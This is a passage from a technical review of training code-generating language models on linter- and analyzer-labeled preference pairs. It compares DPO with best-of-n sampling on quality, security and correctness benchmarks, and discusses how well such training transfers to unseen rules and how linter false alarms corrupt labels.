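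People saw no clear improvement from DPO either. Kadam and a colleague rated programs from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. DPO's average was 0.02 points above that of best-of-4, with an uncertainty of about 0.26. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small enough that a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. It had 110 programs per model, spread over eleven methods for the Gemma models, and an even spread would give about twenty DPO programs in total. The other raters in the study, who checked part of the sample, also work at Kadam's company.

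Across the whole sample, Kadam's ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the issue count, so programs with fewer issues were usually better. The issue count is therefore a reasonable way to compare ordinary code, but the code may not keep improving once training and ranking both push the count down.

The security results show the same pattern. On PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 prompts based on Stack Overflow questions, DPO produced fewer programs with security findings than best-of-4 did: 28.5% compared with 35.6% on the 31B model, and 29.9% compared with 38.3% on the 26B model. On BaxBench, where programs have to work and withstand real attacks, DPO scored about a point lower than best-of-4 on both models.

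DPO may have helped on CWEval. With one call, it raised the share of working, secure programs by nearly 7 points on both models, though neither gain exceeds its uncertainty. With sixteen calls, DPO was 11 points ahead of best-of-n on the 31B model, partly because the ranker again chose badly and the untrained model did worse with sixteen samples than with one. Kadam's results therefore don't rule out a real gain in security, but they don't show a consistent one.

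### A loss on HumanEval+ but not on newer problems

DPO's effect on correctness depends heavily on the benchmark and the model. The largest change was on HumanEval+, where the 31B model's pass@1 with one call fell from 96.1% to 80.4% after DPO, a loss of about 26 of the 164 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also lowered it, to 88.4% and 86.7%. The 26B model's pass@1 rose from 89.2% to 92.8% after DPO.

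The newer problems tell a different story. LiveCodeBench contributes problems dated after the Gemma models' training data ends in January 2025. The Codeforces contests took place after July 1, 2026, and DeepSWE consists of long tasks in real repositories that its developers wrote in 2026. These are pass rates, with four calls for best-of-4 and DPO:

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained, one call | Best-of-4 | DPO |
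|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 69.9% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| | Codeforces contests | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.0% |
| | DeepSWE | 15.5% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| 26B | HumanEval+ | 89.2% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 77.1% | 79.7% | 76.7% |
| | Codeforces contests | 23.0% | 24.1% | 22.9% |
| | DeepSWE | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.5% |

Kadam gives two possible explanations for the loss. HumanEval's problems are old and public, so the 31B model may have memorized some of the solutions, and further training may have disturbed that memory without making the model worse at programming. Or the cause may be a ceiling, since a model that already solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve and much more room to get worse. A ceiling explains why no gains offset the losses, but it doesn't explain what caused them.

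Likelihood displacement is a third candidate, but it would be odd for displacement to spare both the newer problems and the 26B model.

Kadam relies mainly on the Codeforces contests as evidence that the loss is specific to HumanEval+, but the contest results are too imprecise to rule out a similar loss there. With four calls, the 31B model lost about 11% of the HumanEval+ tasks it had solved. Losing the same proportion of contest problems would lower its score from 27.7% to about 24.6%, a drop of about 3 points, while the uncertainty in the contest score is 6.3 points.

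LiveCodeBench is stronger evidence. An 11% loss there would be nearly 8 points, which is more than the uncertainty of 5.8 points, but the score rose by about 8 points. It was also slightly higher than the best-of-4 score, so the ranker alone doesn't explain the rise.

However, the results on newer problems all come from four calls, where the ranker has discarded programs that fail the examples. Someone who takes the DPO model's first program doesn't get that filtering. Yin and colleagues also suspect that DPO lowers pass rates, and they give this as the reason it did poorly when programs had to be both simple and correct. Anyone training on pairs should therefore test the model on recent problems with a single call.

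Broken programs could also have lowered DPO's issue count, because Kadam counted issues in all programs, including those that fail their tests. This probably isn't the main reason for the reduction, since DPO also lowered the 26B model's count without lowering its HumanEval+ score.

### Sixty-six published techniques

Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on the 31B model, each in the configuration its authors recommend. Ten of them train the model. The baseline was best-of-n with an average of 4.19 calls per task, about four times as many as most trained models used. To make the comparison fairer, Kadam also compared the ten with a single call and with best-of-2.

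| Baseline | Training methods that did better on every measure they target |
|---|---|
| One untrained call | 7 of 10 |
| Best-of-2 | 3 of 10 |
| Best-of-4 | 0 of 10 |

These counts don't account for uncertainty. A method with no effect would still beat a single call about half the time on any one measure, so 7 out of 10 is only weak evidence that this kind of training helps.

Of the 66 techniques, only CodeChain, which has the model revise its own programs, beat best-of-4 on its main measure by more than the uncertainty. About two of the 66 would be expected to do so by chance. Twenty-two did clearly worse, and the other 43 were not clearly better or worse.

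The 29 security techniques show the same pattern as ProSec and SVEN. Compared with best-of-4, 23 of them produced fewer programs that CyberSecEval's rule-based detector flagged as insecure, but only six produced a larger share of programs that CWEval found both secure and working. Training on data labeled by a detector is therefore much more likely to reduce that detector's findings than to produce more usable secure code.

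Several of the 66 techniques learn from paired programs, but none of them clearly beat best-of-4 on its main measure. They include SVEN, SafeCoder, DuoSteer and CodeDPO, which uses preference pairs to make programs faster. Another entry, "SFT + DPO", probably comes from *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), in which a language model judged the answers used for training. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO raised Code Llama's win rate by 6.2% in that paper, compared with 4.8% for DPO alone. But Kadam points out that the same judge that labeled the training data also helped evaluate the result.

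The re-evaluation tested plain DPO and SVEN against repeated sampling, but not the three methods that pair a flagged program with a model-written repair and train on the difference: Lu and colleagues' method, ProSec and localized preference optimization. The pairs in these three methods isolate a finding best. Kadam's review covers all three, but the 66 techniques were chosen by citations and reported gains, and none of the three qualified.

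## Does the training carry over to other rules and other analyzers?

Most studies of this training count findings with the same rules that were used to label the training data. A model can do well on such a test by learning which patterns an analyzer reports, even if its code is otherwise no better. Kadam's results suggest this may be happening, since DPO reduced the issue count much more than it improved measures that don't depend on the analyzers.

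Lu and colleagues discuss this objection to their method of training on repairs of single findings. They tested the trained models on tasks from three benchmarks that they hadn't used in training. This is the share of programs without a finding under any of their 527 rules:

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Lu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | MBPP | 3.3% | 5.8% | 36.5% | 39.6% |
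| | LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 10.5% | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| | CodeContests | 11.7% | 5.4% | 48.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP | 18.5% | 2.1% | 49.0% | 64.6% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 26.0% | 7.8% | 33.1% | 46.1% |
| | CodeContests | 8.6% | 3.3% | 22.4% | 48.8% |

With their loss function, pass@5 changed by between −0.5 and +3.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning probably did badly because GPT-4 repaired only one finding per program, so the "good" examples still contained the other findings.

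The ranking loss produced most of the gain. Lu and colleagues score each program as 1/(1 + n), where n is its number of findings, with each error counted as five. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder's average score rose from 40.4% to 71.8%, but only to 42.7% without the ranking loss. Giving all tokens equal weight lowered the average by 2 to 3 points on two benchmarks and by 13 on CodeContests. Without the KL penalty, pass@5 on CodeContests fell from 17.7% to 8.9%.

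Lu and colleagues argue that counting the findings they trained the model to reduce is the right test, because reducing those findings was their goal. The test tasks are new, so the model can't have succeeded by repeating memorized repairs. They consider transfer to unseen rules a separate question, and argue that training on pairs that reduce branching to satisfy R0912 doesn't teach a model to drop the unnecessary `else` that R1705 reports.

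This is good support for the claim that the model avoids known findings on new tasks, but it doesn't establish that the code is better in ways the rules don't measure. The best evidence of that broader improvement is a blind comparison of 100 pairs of programs by eight reviewers, four of them professional developers. On average, they preferred the trained DeepSeek-Coder's program in 78.9% of pairs and the original model's in 13.3%. But they too had a refresher on coding standards and code smells beforehand, so they were probably looking for much the same faults that linters detect.

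### The 363 rules without training pairs

The training pairs cover 164 of the 527 rules. Lu and colleagues' main results combine findings under these rules with findings under the other 363, though they could have counted the two groups separately without training another model.

The separate count might be less informative than it sounds. A rule has no pairs only if the model's working programs never broke it or no repair passed the checks. Many of the 363 rules without pairs therefore probably concern code that rarely appears in short programming exercises. If so, the evaluation mostly covers the 164 trained rules and is narrower than the figure of 527 suggests.

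Among DeepSeek-Coder's programs that passed every LiveCodeBench test, the reported share with no findings rose from 55.1% before training to 90.6% after. So at most 9.4% of the passing programs had a finding under an untrained rule after training. But the share with such a finding could have been just as low before training.

A better test would be to remove all the pairs for a common rule such as R1705, retrain the model, and check whether it still breaks that rule less often. Each run would take only a few hours.

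For security, the closest test of whether the training carries over is He and Vechev's evaluation of SVEN on types of weakness outside its training data. The secure prefix helped on those too, but the gains were smaller and uneven.

### Detecting violations of unseen rules

In *MetaLint*, Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to unseen rules much more thoroughly, but their models find rule violations instead of writing programs. The prompt contains a file of code and a description of one rule, usually with an example, and the model lists the lines that break the rule or answers that there are none.

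They ran the linter Ruff on public Python code to get training labels and built 53,000 examples covering 50 rules. They trained the model on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, then sampled five answers per example and scored each by comparing its line numbers with Ruff's. For DPO, they paired answers whose scores differed by more than 0.2.

One test covers 50 Ruff rules, of which 5 were in the training data, 10 resembled rules in it and 35 were unrelated. A harder test has 536 examples for 15 practices from Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), the documents that propose changes to the language. Linters can't reliably detect violations of these practices. For example, PEP 506 recommends the `secrets` module over `random` for passwords, but calling `random.choice` is fine in a card game, so whether a call is a violation depends on what the code is for.

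These are the results for Qwen3-4B, answering without step-by-step reasoning. The F-score combines precision, the share of flagged files that really break the rule, with recall, the share of rule-breaking files that the model flags:

| | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff rules, F-score | 35.4% | 45.0% | 78.7% |
| PEP practices, precision | 52.7% | 43.3% | 70.3% |
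| PEP practices, recall | 17.2% | 8.2% | 70.4% |
| PEP practices, F-score | 25.9% | 13.8% | 70.4% |
| PEP practices, F-score for exact lines | 8.8% | 2.9% | 25.0% |

The improvement on Ruff rules is good evidence of transfer, since 45 of the 50 rules weren't in the training data. The PEP result is weaker than the rise from 25.9% to 70.4% suggests. About 52% of the PEP examples contain a violation, so a model that flagged every file would have an F-score of about 68%. The trained model does better than flagging every file, with a precision of 70.3%, but it seldom finds the exact lines. With step-by-step reasoning, the untrained model reached 53.5%, and training raised that to 64.7%.

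Naik and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorize the training rules while DPO generalizes. The balance of the data could also explain the difference. About 70% of the fine-tuning examples had no violation, which may have taught the model to answer "none" too often. For DPO, Naik and colleagues kept only 5% of such examples, because including more of them limited the gains in recall. When all of them were removed, accuracy on files without violations fell from nearly 99% to between 70% and 80%. Some of DPO's advantage therefore probably comes from flagging code more often.

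Detecting a violation is also easier than avoiding one. MetaLint's prompt describes the rule, whereas a model writing a program usually gets only the task. MetaLint's DPO loss trains the model to prefer an accurate list of the lines that break the rule. It doesn't directly make the model less likely to write `random.choice` in a password generator, and Naik and colleagues didn't test whether the training has that effect.

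The security experiments suggest that a model can recognize or repair a flaw and still write code that contains it. Xu and colleagues found that models often repair weaknesses that they don't avoid on their own. In Yan and Yao's experiments, the parts of the network that best distinguished secure from vulnerable programs often had little effect on the code the model wrote. A detector like MetaLint's could still label training pairs for practices that no linter covers, but about 30% of MetaLint's flags on the PEP examples were wrong.

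### Repairing findings in three languages

*LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a working program and its linter findings, and the model has to edit the program to remove the findings without breaking it. The benchmark has 13,061 programs in C++, Python and Java, with findings from clang-tidy, Pylint and PMD respectively.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to turn a program and its findings into a cleaned version, using 1,196 other problems with cleaned versions written by GPT-5.2. The table gives the changes from the untrained models in percentage points. "Findings removed" is net of new findings and covers only revisions that still pass their tests.

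| Model | Measure | C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Findings removed | +89.6 | +78.9 | +56.6 |
| | Revisions that still work | −22.5 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| 3B | Findings removed | +81.2 | +73.7 | +63.3 |
| | Revisions that still work | −4.5 | +23.1 | +11.8 |
| 7B | Findings removed | +56.6 | +53.7 | +23.0 |
| | Revisions that still work | −2.4 | +23.6 | −1.9 |

The training removed more findings in every language and at every size. But the training data included all three languages, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new one. MetaLint doesn't test this either, because Naik and colleagues trained separate models for Python and Java.

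Training had mixed effects on whether the programs still worked. The large gains in Python came from a low base, since the untrained 3B and 7B models had broken about 65% of the Python programs. The Java changes are too small to interpret. All the Java pass rates are multiples of 1/51, so they apparently come from only 51 programs, and the 7B model's loss of 1.9 points corresponds to one program.

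Deng and colleagues also trained models to write GPT-5.2's cleaned program directly from the task description, which is closer to ordinary code generation, but tested them on revising programs. The training helped with this different task, though the size of the benefit varied widely. The 7B model removed 47.9% of findings, compared with 24.7% before training. The 0.5B model had added slightly more findings than it removed; after training it removed 9.1%, but fewer of its revisions still worked. The 3B model barely improved, from 9.5% to 10.2%, and introduced twice as many new findings.

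Stronger models also broke many programs. GPT-5.4-mini removed 90.4% of the findings in its successful revisions, but only 68.3% of its revisions still worked. Most of the failed revisions ran but gave a wrong answer, so a compile check would have missed them. Even among programs with a single finding, 17.9% of its revisions failed, though this sample was apparently only 39 programs.

This problem could affect any training pairs built from model-written repairs. Lu and colleagues discarded repairs that failed the tests, but ProSec and DiSCo had no tests to run. If their repairs fail at close to this rate, many of their pairs teach a model to prefer a broken program.

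### What a second analyzer finds

Deng and colleagues also checked files with an additional analyzer for each language. The main analyzer passed, but the additional one flagged, 16% of the C++ files (Cppcheck), 32% of the Python files (Ruff), and 49% of the Java files (Checkstyle). They don't specify whether the files were original programs or revisions. The files were probably revisions, because the original programs in the benchmark all seem to have at least one finding from the main analyzer.

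These shares show that "no findings" depends heavily on which analyzer a researcher runs. They don't measure how many serious faults the main analyzers missed, since Checkstyle, for instance, mostly checks formatting and naming.

The rule lists of Python linters differ just as much. Yang and colleagues compared Ruff, Pylint, Flake8, Mypy and Black, and found that 56% of the 1,551 rules exist in only one of the five and that none exist in all five.

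| Linter | Rules | Rules found in no other linter |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff | 863 | 567 |
| Pylint | 469 | 226 |
| Flake8 | 127 | 16 |
| Mypy | 70 | 46 |
| Black | 22 | 10 |

Flake8 would be a poor second linter for an independent check, since other linters share all but 16 of its rules. Lu and colleagues trained with rules from Pylint, Flake8 and SonarQube, so the 623 rules that Yang and colleagues found only in Ruff, Mypy or Black would make a better test. Yang and colleagues didn't study SonarQube, though, so it may cover some of those rules.

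Even linters that share a rule can give different results for the same program. Yang and colleagues matched rules by their documentation, and two linters may have different limits for the same rule, as in the example with too many branches.

### When a false alarm becomes a label

A false alarm is a finding on code that needs no repair. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often false alarms occur, but they recorded which rules projects disable. Of the projects that configure Pylint, 62.7% disable at least one of the five most commonly disabled rules, which include the rules against too many arguments and classes with too few public methods. A disabled rule isn't necessarily wrong, since its findings may be accurate but not worth acting on.

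Some rules even contradict each other. Flake8 has one rule against starting a new line with an operator and another against ending a line with one:

```python
total = (price
         + tax)    # breaks W503

total = (price +
         tax)      # breaks W504
```

Among projects that configure Flake8, 49.1% disable W503, which flags a line break before a binary operator, and 17.9% disable W504, which flags a line break after one. If a training set included pairs for both rules, some pairs would train the model to move the operator up a line and others would train it to move the operator back down. Checking that each repair removes its target finding wouldn't reveal the conflict.

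Other false alarms depend on context that the linter doesn't have. Suppose a program has this function, which a window system calls with the details of each mouse click:

```python
def on_click(event):
    refresh()
```

Pylint reports an unused `event` argument in a click handler under W0613. The report is accurate, but if GPT-4 tries to fix the function by deleting the argument, every click will cause an error. If no test simulates a click, the broken function passes the tests and becomes the compliant program in the training pair. Comparative prefix-tuning made W0613 findings much rarer, but the count alone doesn't show how many of the missing arguments the programs needed.

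Mistakes like this are harder to overcome than random labeling errors. When Zhu and colleagues reversed 30% of their labels at random, the correct labels still outnumbered the wrong ones for any common pattern. A linter repeats the same mistake wherever a pattern appears, so it can reverse the labels in every pair with that pattern. Adding more pairs from the same linter then reinforces the error.

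A test with the same linter counts the result as an improvement, because the false alarm disappears along with the good code that caused it. Another analyzer can reveal the problem only if it has a rule against the new code. A test that simulates a click would be more reliable for `on_click`.
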